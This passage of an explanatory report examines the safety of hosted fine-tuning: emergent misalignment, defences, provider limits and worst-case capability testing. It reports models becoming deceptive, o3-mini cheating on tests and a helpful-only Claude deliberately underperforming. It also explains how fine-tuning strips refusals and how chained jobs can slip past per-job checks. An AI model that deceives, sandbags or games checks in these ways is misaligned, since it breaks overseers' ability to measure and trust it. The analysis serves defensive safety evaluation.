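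Newer models do not settle the matter. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on 13 datasets and tested eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content. They left out test items on the same subject as the training data. For each behaviour they calculated

Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

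which gives the increase as a share of the largest increase possible. If a model deceives in 60% of test cases before training and 77% afterwards, Δ is 0.17/0.40, or about 0.43. Averaged over behaviours and datasets, Δ ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relationship to size. The two most recent models had the lowest averages. But one of them, Gemma-4-31B, still had a Δ of 0.425 for deception, and the near-zero result for Qwen may reflect an unusual design that LoRA adapters only partly reach.

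It is also unclear whether the models have become malicious or merely confused. All eight models in Domingues's study gave fewer coherent answers after training, and Ministral also lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of ability, so lost competence may explain part of its high misalignment score. It cannot explain everything, because Domingues and colleagues excluded incoherent answers, as Betley's group had, and models trained on the same prompts with good answers showed almost no misalignment. The scores are also rough, because language models assign them. Li's group compared its judge model with a human on 200 answers and found a correlation of only about 0.6.

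The practical importance of these findings is harder to judge. Betley and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may not predict a model's ability to cause harm in real situations. Many of the published answers are so blatantly malicious that a customer who tried the model would notice them. Providers should worry more about a model that becomes somewhat more deceptive without saying anything outrageous, as the test-cheating o3-mini did. These experiments also used older models, so the size of the effect in the newest closed models that customers can tune is uncertain.

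### Prevention and reversal

Schreiber and Goldstein argue that the misalignment comes from training for too long. In the open models that became misaligned, stopping training before the misalignment appeared preserved 93% of the learned skill on average, though only 75% in one run. They could not obtain intermediate versions of GPT-4o, so they cut its learning rate to 3% of the usual value. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of task performance.

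Betley's group doubts that early stopping is enough, because its Qwen model was still improving at the coding task after misalignment had begun. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different learning schedules on one task and found that no strong run behaved better elsewhere while fitting the training data equally well. The disagreement is partly about how much task performance a customer would give up. Early stopping also faces a practical obstacle, because Schreiber and Goldstein's models became misaligned within a single pass over the data, while hosts save a checkpoint only after each full pass. Only the provider could check more often.

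*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) compares defences that a provider could build into its service. The table gives the share of misaligned answers to general questions after training Qwen2.5-7B on four flawed datasets. "Added examples" means mixing in 5% of harmless examples, chosen because misaligned models assign them much lower probabilities than aligned models do. "Steering" adds an "evil" direction to the activations during training, so that training moves the weights less in that direction. "Drift penalty" penalises the model for departing from the original model's probabilities. "Inoculation" adds an instruction to be evil to the training prompts and removes it afterwards, so that training does less to make the model evil without the instruction.

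| Flawed data | No defence | Added examples | Steering | Drift penalty | Inoculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Legal advice | 25.3% | 0.8% | 1.0% | 2.2% | 16.5% |
| Medical advice | 19.8% | 1.5% | 0.2% | 1.6% | 9.8% |
| Security advice | 26.3% | 1.3% | 1.8% | 2.0% | 17.9% |

The best defence depends on what else the customer wants the model to learn. The drift penalty stopped the model from learning arithmetic with redefined symbols, a task far from its usual behaviour. With steering, reinforcement training on mathematics ended at between 38% and 66% accuracy, compared with 91% without it. The added examples interfered with neither task and cut misalignment by 94% on average. But they did not correct the narrow fault, so a model trained on bad legal advice still gave it about as often as before. Kaczér's group counts this as an advantage because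 the defence does not interfere with the customer's task, but the customer's end users would still receive the bad advice.

Inoculation worked better in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), which reports that a single such instruction almost completely removed the effect for three narrow datasets. Dubiński's group confirmed the improvement on ordinary tests, but found that some later prompts, including harmless ones, could bring the misbehaviour back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that the strongest of these prompts produce activations close to those produced by the training instruction.

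Misalignment that has already appeared can be easy to reduce. Wang's group further trained a version of GPT-4o, previously trained on insecure code, on secure code. The share of misaligned answers fell to 0.1% after about 120 examples, though the group says elsewhere that full suppression took 200. Training on correct health advice worked almost as well, reducing the share to 0.5%. Some other bad behaviours had not fully returned to their original levels after a longer run.

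Rao's group found that a similarly rapid recovery in Qwen2.5-14B depended largely on the corrective answers being much longer than the bad ones. With lengths matched, later bad training could misalign the model again. After 10,000 good examples, Dubiński's GPT-4o model gave almost no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, but still gave them 0.41% of the time when the questions resembled the coding data. Brief training on good examples is therefore useful, but a provider cannot assume that it has restored the original model.

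### What a provider's tests can miss

A provider that tests only whether a fine-tuned model refuses harmful requests could approve most of the insecure-code models, since they still refuse. Screening the training data for harmful content can also miss the problem, because the data need not contain the kinds of harm the model later produces.

Even questions designed to detect emergent misalignment miss some cases. In Domingues's experiments, the eight models trained on insecure code scored an average of zero on Betley's eight questions, yet discrimination had risen (Δ = 0.18). Models trained on one set of wrong mathematics answers also scored zero, but deception had risen (Δ = 0.31). To catch such changes, a provider would have to test several behaviours separately and compare each result with the original model's.

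The wording of test questions also affects how much misalignment a test finds. Dubiński's group mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, which could happen by accident in a customer's file. When 20% of the mix was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the plain questions but to 22.3% of the same questions in a format similar to the coding data. Because the provider or host has the customer's file, it could write some of its test questions in the same style.

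A provider could also look inside the model. In Wang's mixtures, the toxic persona feature rose noticeably when only 5% of the examples were bad, even though the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. The feature also rose in a version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on programming tests. Wang's group found the feature by studying models already known to be misaligned, so it may not reveal an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour.

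## Deciding which modifications customers may make

Before any customer uploads a file, a provider can decide how customers may modify its model. The permitted range is the set of all modifications a service allows. The provider or host sets it by choosing which base models, training methods, data, settings and customers to accept. A narrower range leaves fewer possible results to worry about but turns away some customers with harmless needs.

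The table compares the main limits at four companies. Google's data limits are those Google Cloud set for Gemini 2.5. Amazon's limit on prompts comes from *Fine-tune Amazon Nova models with reinforcement fine-tuning*, by its cloud division, AWS, and its limit on passes comes from *Customize Amazon Nova models with Amazon Bedrock fine-tuning* (2026).

| Company | Newest closed model open to fine-tuning | Limits on data | Passes over the data | Fine-tuning a fine-tuned model |
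|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | At least 10 examples | Customer can set | Yes |
| Microsoft | GPT-5, for approved customers | At least 10 examples, under 512 MB per file | Customer can set | Yes, for OpenAI's models only |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | At most 1 GB and 10 million text examples | Customer can set | Yes, in certain orders |
| Amazon | Nova 2 Lite | At most 20,000 prompts for RFT | 1 to 5 | Yes, through its SageMaker AI service |

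### Base models

Providers usually open older or smaller models to fine-tuning, which limits how capable the result can be. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026), Google made four Gemini 4 models generally available in October and November 2026, but the newest model it opened to fine-tuning in those months was Gemini 3.8 Flash. The newest closed model that Microsoft lets customers fine-tune is GPT-5, which dates from August 2025. OpenAI will shut down the original GPT-5 on its own platform on 11 December 2026. In July 2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed only one Claude model, Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024.

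When a provider retires a model, customers who fine-tuned it can be left without a replacement. One customer in the forum thread *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models* was running fine-tuned versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro in production. Google was due to shut that model down on 17 June 2026 and did not yet offer supervised fine-tuning for any Gemini 3 model. It has since made supervised fine-tuning available for several Gemini 3 models, all from the smaller Flash lines.

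Letting customers fine-tune only small models may be a weaker safeguard than it seems, because a small model may be enough for a narrow task. GlobalFoundries, a chip manufacturer, reported in a testimonial on AWS's website that its customised Nova 2 Lite beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 20 percentage points on function calls and 16 on writing new code. AWS chose the testimonial to promote its service, but if fine-tuning can make a small model outperform a larger one in chip design, it might do so in a dangerous field too.

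Restricting an old closed model also achieves little once better open ones exist. Amazon (2026) published the weights of Ergo in December 2026. Ergo scored 74.2% on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, while GPT-5.5, which is newer than any closed OpenAI model that customers can tune, scored 69.2%. Anyone can retrain Ergo without a host monitoring the work, so limits on tuning GPT-4.1 probably prevent little misuse in coding. This reasoning does not extend to the best closed models, which can still outperform Ergo. On tasks from Amazon's own businesses, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 85.3% and Ergo scored 65.4%.

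### Methods and graders

Microsoft accepts only supervised fine-tuning (SFT) for GPT-4o mini, SFT and direct preference optimization for GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 family, and only reinforcement fine-tuning for o4-mini and GPT-5. A GPT-5 customer therefore cannot supply harmful answers for the model to copy, which is how researchers removed refusals in 2023. The restriction also excludes a company that has a good archive of answers but no reliable way to score new ones. It does not prevent broad misalignment, which Wang's group produced in o3-mini with a grader that rewarded wrong answers.

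With RFT, the provider must also decide what graders to accept. Google Cloud lets a customer combine up to 16 weighted graders in one job. A grader can compare the answer with a reference text, ask a Gemini model to judge it, run the customer's Python code in an isolated environment, or send the answer to a web service that the customer has built. The weights matter as much as the graders themselves. Suppose one grader rewards accuracy and another rewards agreeing with the user, with weights of 0.1 and 0.9:

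reward = 0.1 × accuracy + 0.9 × agreement

This job mostly teaches flattery, which a reviewer who read only the accuracy grader would miss. A host could make review easier by allowing only reference texts and its own judge model for grading, but that would exclude many customers for whom RFT works best, such as those who score code by running it.

### Data and training settings

The ten-example minimum is there to make fine-tuning useful. It does almost nothing for safety, because ten examples were enough to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals in Qi's experiment. Raising the minimum would mainly hurt small customers, since an attacker could put the same ten examples in a longer file.

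A maximum file size limits how much new material a model can learn from one job. Hosts can also restrict the type of data. Of the closed models Microsoft hosts, only GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 can be fine-tuned on images. Google accepts text, images and audio for reinforcement learning fine-tuning, and also video for Gemini 3.5 Flash, according to Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models*. A text-only service has less to screen, but customers can't use it to train a model to read scanned invoices.

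The number of passes over the data, the learning rate and the adapter size affect how strongly the data can change the model. Amazon's cap of five passes mostly limits customers with very small datasets, who may need more repetition. Learning rate multipliers are hard to compare between hosts because each host applies them to a different base rate. Microsoft multiplies the rate used in the model's original training and suggests values between 0.02 and 0.2. Google multiplies the rate that Google Cloud recommends for tuning, and its default is 1.

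A cap on the learning rate could prevent some accidental damage. Lower rates generally preserved more refusals in Qi's experiments on Llama and reduced emergent misalignment in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments on GPT-4o. But with a cap, the model may learn too slowly when a customer's task is very different from anything it already does.

Limiting adapter size looks less promising as a safety control. Google Cloud's *Tuning API* offers sizes of 1, 4, 8 and 16. Arditi's group removed refusals from open models with a rank-one change to each matrix, and if Google's sizes refer to rank, even the smallest adapter could in principle represent that change. A size limit would also make it harder for customers to teach complex tasks.

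### Intermediate versions and eligible customers

A single fine-tuning job can produce several usable models. OpenAI and Microsoft keep the versions from the last three passes through the training data. Google saves about one per pass, or around ten for longer jobs, and puts each into service as training proceeds, according to Google Cloud's *Use checkpoints in Gemini model tuning*. Testing only the final model for safety would miss the others, and a test at the end of the job may come after the customer has used an earlier version. When a customer pauses a job to use the model as it stands, Microsoft deals with this problem by completing its safety evaluations first.

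Releasing only the final version of a fine-tuned model would give the provider fewer models to test, but customers could not go back to a version from before the model began memorising its training file. An earlier version might also be safer, since misalignment can appear late in training.

Limiting who may use the service reduces the number of people who could misuse it, but it does not restrict what each of them can do. Microsoft requires approval for GPT-5 fine-tuning. Google Cloud has a list of approved customers for versions of Gemini 4 meant for defensive cybersecurity, but its autumn 2026 announcements about fine-tuning mention no such list. This is a little inconsistent, because a customer's own training can also loosen a model's refusals. Approval delays legitimate customers, and the smallest ones may find it hardest to get.

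### Nova Forge

Amazon's Nova Forge allows much deeper changes than the services in the table. Developers normally train a model in three stages. Pre-training uses enormous amounts of text, mid-training uses more specialised material, and post-training teaches the model to follow instructions and usually includes most of the safety training. Ordinary fine-tuning begins after all three. Nova Forge offers customers saved versions of Amazon's Nova models from each stage, so they can add their own data earlier, according to AWS's *Introducing Amazon Nova Forge*.

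A customer who starts from a pre-trained version probably has few refusals to remove, since most safety training comes later. AWS supplies its own training data for customers to mix with theirs, and reports that mixing helps preserve general skills and "safety benefits". AWS presents mixing as optional, so the safety of the finished model depends partly on what data the customer includes.

Customers can also adjust the model's safety and content moderation settings, and some have good reasons to. Reddit, for example, is using Nova Forge to replace several moderation models with one, and a moderation model has to process abusive posts that a general assistant might decline to handle.

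AWS offers full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, as well as LoRA. For reinforcement learning, customers can score answers on their own systems, for example with chemistry tools that rate molecular designs. AWS receives the scores but may not see the rule that produced them, which makes this kind of grader harder to review than one that runs on AWS's machines.

SiliconANGLE's *AWS introduces Nova Forge for training bespoke 'Novella' frontier models* (2025) reports that AWS told CNBC Nova Forge would cost $100,000 a year. That price probably deters casual misuse and keeps the number of customers low enough for AWS to examine each one, although its launch announcement describes no such review. AWS also hosts the finished models privately on Bedrock, so it could still filter their answers or withdraw them. But it cannot assume that every customer starts with a model that has completed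 its safety training.

### Why a limit on computation does not limit behaviour

File size and the number of passes together determine how much computation a job uses. A standard estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N is the number of active parameters (the weights the model uses for each token) and D is the number of tokens it trains on, counting repeats. Running a token through the model takes about two operations per weight, one multiplication and one addition. Training then works backwards from the error. It takes about two operations per weight to trace the error through the layers and another two to calculate how each weight should change, which makes six in total.

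Take Microsoft's largest file. At four bytes per token, 512 MB holds 128 million tokens, or roughly a thousand books. Three passes make 384 million. For a hypothetical model with 100 billion active parameters,

C ≈ 6 × 10¹¹ × 3.84 × 10⁸ ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁰ operations.

LoRA would need about a third less compute, because the original weights stay fixed and training calculates changes only for the small adapter. At the $25 per million tokens that OpenAI charged to fine-tune GPT-4o in 2024, the job would cost $9,600.

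Training five times on ten examples of 500 tokens each processes 25,000 tokens and takes 1.5 × 10¹⁶ operations, about one fifteen-thousandth of the larger job. Training on the phone company's fifty call summaries in three passes takes three times as much computation. A limit low enough to block the ten-example job would therefore block the phone company's job too.

Computation is also a poor guide to how often training adjusts the weights. The number of adjustments, or steps, is

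steps = passes × examples / batch size

If the customer leaves the batch size on automatic, Microsoft sets it to 0.2% of the examples, up to 256. The full file holds 256,000 examples of 500 tokens, so three passes take 3,000 steps. The phone company's job, with one example per batch, takes 150 steps. The large job uses 5,120 times as much computation but only 20 times as many steps. Qi's ten-example job on Llama took five steps. The direction in which those steps push the model matters most for refusals, and no count of operations measures it.

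A limit on computation is useful when the worry is that fine-tuning will teach a model something dangerous, because it restricts how much new knowledge a customer can add. The 10 billion tokens of case law that Harvey used for its custom model, for example, would fill about 78 files of the largest size Microsoft allows. EU guidance instead uses computation to help decide who is legally responsible for a modified model.

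### Arguing about the worst dataset

The provider needs to know how dangerous the worst model in the permitted range could be. Write R for the range, j for one job within it, and h(j) for the danger of the model that job produces. The provider is interested in

H(R) = the largest value of h(j) for any job j in R.

A provider cannot test every possible job. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible files of ten 500-token examples, though most would be gibberish. The worst result the provider finds in testing is therefore a lower bound on H(R).

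The same definition helps show which limits are worth having. Narrowing the range can never increase H(R), but it reduces H(R) only if it removes the most dangerous jobs. Cutting the file limit from 512 MB to 50 MB would rule out almost all possible files, but if ten examples are enough to remove the refusals, the worst case for refusals would not change. Withdrawing the most capable base model would remove only one item from the list but could lower H(R) a great deal.

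The provider needs a safety argument that covers datasets it has not tested. It can assume that some customer will remove every refusal, then show that the model still could not do serious harm. This makes the exact contents of each customer's dataset much less important, and it is most convincing for old or weak models. The provider still has to consider abilities that the customer's data might add, so it needs a realistic stand-in for the worst dataset. If the model would be dangerous without refusals, the provider has to allow a narrower range of modifications or rely on later checks to catch dangerous fine-tuning jobs.

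### Repeated fine-tuning

An analysis of single fine-tuning jobs can be wrong about a series of them because it normally assumes that each job starts from the provider's original model, with its safety training intact. When a customer fine-tunes a model that has already been fine-tuned, the second job starts from whatever the first one produced.

Limits that apply to each job also add up. Two jobs with Amazon's maximum of five passes give ten passes in total. Adapters can accumulate too. If the host merges the first adapter into the weights before training a second, the result is

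W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂

and two adapters of rank 8 can together make a change of rank 16. A provider that based its safety argument on a maximum amount of data or training would find that the maximum no longer holds.

The order of the methods also matters. RFT can reinforce only answers that the model sometimes gives. If the original model gives a certain kind of answer once in a million attempts, an RFT job with 5,000 attempts has about a 0.5% chance of producing even one to reward. After an SFT job has made such answers common, the same RFT job can reward hundreds of them. Testing each method separately on the original model would not reveal what they can do together. Honest customers benefit from the combination for the same reason, and Google Cloud recommends SFT followed by RFT for combining strict formatting with better reasoning. Its overview lists three permitted sequences: SFT followed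 by more SFT, SFT followed by RFT, and RFT followed by more RFT.

A safety check can fail in a similar way if it compares each model only with the one before it. Suppose a host blocks any job that raises the rate of harmful answers by more than two percentage points. Ten successive jobs could all pass and still raise the rate by 20 points. Comparing every version with the provider's original model would avoid this. The host would also need a record of the earlier models each version was built from. Microsoft lets customers copy saved versions from one subscription to another, so there the record would have to stay with each copy.

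The simplest solution is to make every job start from the original model. Customers would lose some convenience, since Google Cloud describes continued tuning as a more efficient way to experiment and to keep a model up to date. The cost would be minor for small customers. If the phone company added fifty examples a month and retrained from scratch on all 600 at the end of the year, three passes would cost $22.50 at OpenAI's 2024 price for GPT-4o. But a customer with a full 512 MB file would pay $9,600 each time. A customer that needs SFT followed by RFT could not use the service unless the host offered both stages as a single job. For those customers, a host could permit a few approved sequences, apply its limits to the whole series, and test the sequences as well as the individual methods.

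## Testing the worst version of the model a customer could produce

Before a provider opens a model to fine-tuning, it can act as the hostile customer itself. Its staff remove the model's refusals, train it to be as dangerous as they can, and measure the result. The work has five steps:

1. Choose the dangerous abilities to test, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon.
2. Build stand-ins, meaning models that resemble what a hostile customer could produce.
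3. Bring out each stand-in's best performance with good prompts, tools and repeated attempts. This work is called elicitation.
4. Compare the highest score with a threshold fixed before the test, usually one that follows from the developer's safety framework.
5. Decide whether to offer the model, offer it with a narrower permitted range or stronger safeguards, or keep it closed to fine-tuning.

Worst-case testing can leave out some abilities. OpenAI tracks biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes such tests on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. The tests left out self-improvement because the model was far from the threshold and a little more training was unlikely to close the gap. Most of the biology tasks were harmless proxies, such as finding the mistake in a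 laboratory protocol. A high score on these shows that a model has a skill an attacker would need, but not that it could complete an attack.

The number of attempts can matter as much as the training. If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

OpenAI scores its hacking challenges on twelve attempts. A model with a 5% chance of success on each attempt has a 46% chance of succeeding at least once in twelve. This scoring suits an attacker who can retry in private, but it overstates the chances of one working on a live system, where failures may raise an alarm.

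### Three stand-ins

A helpful-only model is the simplest stand-in to build. It shows what the original model can already do but normally refuses, though not what abilities a customer's data could add.

A helpful-only model can also score too low for other reasons. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, from June 2026, reports that a helpful-only version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 still refused some harmful requests. A helpful-only Claude Opus 4.5 deliberately did badly at arithmetic more often than the ordinary version when its instructions gave it a goal that a high score would undermine. The researchers found many similar faults in helpful-only models they trained themselves. Teaching the models a consistent character reduced several of these faults, but one version of that training made deliberate underperformance more common. A provider should therefore count the remaining refusals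 and read the model's reasoning before trusting a low score.

Helpful-only models are also a doubtful starting point for studying emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues found that their helpful-only GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 7% of the time before any further training, and that training on some harmless datasets raised that rate up to threefold. A provider that wants to know how customers' data changes a model's behaviour has to train the ordinary model on that data as well.

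To build a specialist model, the provider collects expert answers on the dangerous subject and trains the helpful-only model on them with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). This imitates a hostile customer who has good data. The result depends heavily on the quality of the answers, and some customers may have better experts than the provider.

The third option is reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) with a grader that a customer could write. The provider can run the job through its own service, under the same limits as a customer. Nobody has to write example answers, so the tuned model can outperform the people who set up the job. But if the grader has loopholes, or the model almost never succeeds at the task before training, the test may understate what a more skilful customer could produce.

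The length of the RFT run matters too. Microsoft pauses RFT jobs when their cost reaches $5,000, but customers can resume them with no further cost limit. A provider that stops its own test at the pause may miss what a customer could produce by continuing.

A careful provider would build all three and use the highest score. It would also repeat the training, because Fraser and colleagues found that results vary by chance between runs.

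### How well fine-tuning reveals hidden abilities

Providers use fine-tuning in these tests because prompts alone can fail to bring out what a model can do. To measure how well fine-tuning recovers hidden abilities, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the abilities without the password, and judged each method by comparing the model's performance with how well it did when given the password.

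A few good examples usually recovered most of the ability. For tasks with long answers, such as programming, one example was often enough. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred, perhaps because the model learns much less from a single letter than from a full solution. Training on one subject also recovered ability in others, sometimes even when each subject had its own password.

Poor examples recovered less of the locked models' ability. When trained on answers from Llama-7B, a weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama-7B but often stayed far below their own best, regardless of the number of examples. Greenblatt's group pointed out that this weakens a test Anthropic ran on Claude 3, which it fine-tuned on answers from an earlier Claude.

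The group also tried reinforcement learning, using only whether each answer was correct as the reward. This recovered most of the locked model's ability in programming, where its weak answers were sometimes right. It worked less well in mathematics, where the locked model was imitating a very weak one and so produced few correct answers to reward.

An artificial lock may be easier to undo than a natural one. In a small experiment, models that had learned the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that had learned it through later fine-tuning. More importantly for a fine-tuning service, the experiments test abilities that a model already has, so they don't measure what a customer could add.

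Later research still treats fine-tuning as a strong way to reveal a model's hidden abilities, but another method has matched it in one study. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that one way of editing a model's activations did as well as fine-tuning on 11 password-locked models. It also describes a 2025 comparison by Hofstätter and colleagues, which found that prompting and fine-tuning could both reveal hidden abilities and recommended fine-tuning. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (November 2026) still describes supervised fine-tuning as the most widely adopted approach. Customers of a hosted service can't edit activations, but a provider could do so to check whether its own fine-tuning missed something, which a higher score from editing would show.

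### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, which allowed anyone to retrain the model. Before the release, Wallace's group tried to build the most dangerous version they could. They assumed an attacker who had technical skill, specialist data and a seven-figure computing budget, but could not train such a model from scratch. They retrained the model with the reinforcement learning system OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

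They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which reduced refusals to nearly zero while preserving its general abilities. For biology, they then trained it to search the web while reasoning and gave it specialist questions, including protocols into which another OpenAI model, o3, had inserted errors. For cybersecurity, they used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player exploits a flaw in a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

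The main comparison was with o3, which OpenAI had judged below its "High" capability threshold. In biology, a model reaches High if it can meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. The table shows the group's main biology results, with expert scores from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

| Test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with experts | Compared with o3 |
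|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions about creating biological threats | About 20% | Higher | Lower |
| Practical laboratory knowledge, multiple choice | 63% (80th percentile) or 80% (most common expert answer) | Between the two | One point higher |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | Lower | Lower |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | Lower | Lower |

Most of the model's improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from the web browser. Testing a helpful-only model with a good search tool would therefore have revealed much of the danger without any specialist training.

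In cybersecurity, the training raised the score on professional challenges only slightly, within the margin of error, leaving it three percentage points below o3's. The original model had never refused these tasks, so the training had no refusals to remove. Most of the model's failures were general ones, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon. The group also tried SFT on successful solutions from a precursor of o3, and several ways of choosing among repeated attempts, but none raised the score by more than four points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set.

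Wallace's group also compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. On most biology tests, at least one of them already came close to gpt-oss. The group did not fine-tune the other models, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field, and OpenAI released the original model.

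That conclusion is plausible, but outsiders can't fully check it. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before release and made 17 recommendations. It noted that o3 had beaten the expert scores in three of four biology tests, which made the test on published protocols especially important. OpenAI then added a test on unpublished protocols, where o3 also fell short of the experts. OpenAI told METR it had set internal biology thresholds in advance, but did not share them. The published results therefore show that gpt-oss was mostly weaker than o3, but not how far o3 was from High.

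### What carries over to a hosted service

In January 2024 a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI) argued that closed models that customers can fine-tune are "much closer to open-access models in risk profile". On that reasoning, the provider of a hosted service can also use the main parts of OpenAI's method, which are to remove refusals, add specialist skills, keep some tasks out of the training and ask outsiders to criticise the plan. The results for gpt-oss apply directly, because AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026) lists gpt-oss-120b among the models that customers can tune.

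Unlike the attacker in OpenAI's test, a customer has to use the host's training methods, stay within its data limits and work without OpenAI's internal system. A budget of $1 million would pay for 200 RFT jobs that each ran up to Microsoft's $5,000 pause. In these respects OpenAI's test was harsher than a hosted service needs, which makes a low score more reassuring.

Some customers, however, may have better data than the provider's testers. Wallace's group listed the small size and incomplete coverage of their training sets as a weakness, and a drug company or a security firm may have far more relevant material. METR pointed out that OpenAI's threat model excluded better-resourced actors, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for its own work and then publishes the weights. Specialist companies are normal customers of a fine-tuning service, so a provider's tests should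 cover the models they could produce. Even if the provider trusts these companies' intentions, their models could end up with dangerous skills, and someone else could gain access to those models.

Some of the findings are specific to gpt-oss. It handles only text, which OpenAI described as a limit on its usefulness in laboratories, whereas customers can fine-tune GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on images. A low score for one model is little evidence that a more capable one would score low, so the provider has to repeat the test for each base model it opens to fine-tuning.

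A worst-case result can sometimes cover later versions of the same model. OpenAI reused its worst-case estimate for gpt-oss when it released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models fine-tuned to classify text, because the fine-tuning added no biology or cybersecurity data. A provider can make the same argument for a customer's fine-tuning job only if it knows what the customer's training file contains.

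### A worked example

Suppose a provider tests one dangerous ability with 200 tasks and decides beforehand that a model scoring 50% or more would be too dangerous to offer without stronger safeguards. It tests the ordinary model, a helpful-only version and a version with specialist training. The results below are invented.

| Version | Tasks solved | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, which refuses | 10 | 5% | 2% to 8% |
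| Helpful-only model | 76 | 38% | 31% to 45% |
| Specialist model | 94 | 47% | 40% to 54% |

The intervals show how far each score might be from the one the model would get on a very large set of similar tasks. For a score s on n tasks, the interval is roughly

s ± 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n)

For the specialist model this is 0.47 ± 1.96 × √(0.47 × 0.53/200), or 0.47 ± 0.07.

The ordinary model's 5% score makes it look very safe, partly because refusals are counted as failures. If the model refused 170 of 200 tasks and solved 10 of the other 30, it solved a third of the tasks it attempted. For this reason, METR asked OpenAI to separate refusals from a lack of ability. In the example, removing the refusals raises the score by 33 percentage points. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, by FAR.AI, calls this difference the safety gap. A customer might be able to close it for a few dollars.

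The helpful-only score could mislead the provider as well. Its whole interval is below the 50% threshold, so a provider that stopped testing there would probably approve the model. The specialist's score is also below 50%, but its interval extends to 54%, so the true score could be above the threshold.

If the score stayed at 47%, the provider would need roughly 1,100 tasks to bring the top of the interval below 50%. Even then, the interval would account only for chance in the selection of tasks. Better training data, another training run or a better set of tools might still produce a stronger model. In its system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI likewise describes its results as a lower bound on what the models can do. It also warns that its intervals can be too narrow, because they reflect repeated attempts at the same problems and do not fully account for differences between problems.

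A score can also be too high, for example if the model finds the answers online. OpenAI blocked websites with solutions when it tested gpt-oss with a browser. Once a provider has dealt with such leaks, most of the remaining doubt is about what the test missed. Leaving a margin would therefore be sensible, for example by treating any score above, say, 40% as reaching the threshold. The specialist model clearly fails under that rule, so the provider has to either keep the model closed, narrow the permitted range and test again, or show that its safeguards are good enough.

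### Arguing from inability or from safeguards

If the specialist model had scored 20%, the provider could have argued from inability, claiming that even a customer who removed every refusal and trained the model on good specialist data would end up with a model too weak to cause the harm in question. At 47%, the provider has to argue from safeguards instead. It accepts that a customer might produce a dangerous model and tries to show that its checks would stop the customer from making or using it. The argument from inability is more robust because it still holds if every filter fails.

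Refusal rates cannot show which argument applies. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, FAR.AI gave several models multiple-choice questions on hazardous chemistry. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o answered 70–75% correctly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. FAR.AI then turned the questions into realistic dangerous requests. GPT-4o complied with half of them, and each of the other three with fewer than 15%. So o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro both refused most requests, but o1 had much more knowledge that a customer could draw out through fine-tuning. FAR.AI concluded that o1 appeared safe behind a controlled interface, as long as OpenAI prevented theft of its weights and fine-tuning attacks. This argument depends on safeguards, and opening such a model to fine-tuning would undermine it unless the provider added other protection.

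A provider may need different safety arguments for different harms. A model could be too weak to attack a network but still able to help with a biological weapon. The provider could then argue that the model lacks the ability to do harm in cybersecurity, but would need safeguards for biology.

An argument that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability can stop being valid even if the model's weights never change. Wallace's group used fairly simple tools and noted that better ones could raise the scores. The host might also add a training method, raise a data limit or let customers run one fine-tuning job on top of another. Each of these changes is a reason to repeat the test.

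As models improve, it is also becoming harder to argue that they are incapable of serious harm. By August 2025 OpenAI was already treating its ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology, and Wallace's group expected that even small open models might eventually reach that level. A provider that wants to open its newest models to fine-tuning will probably have to rely on safeguards instead.

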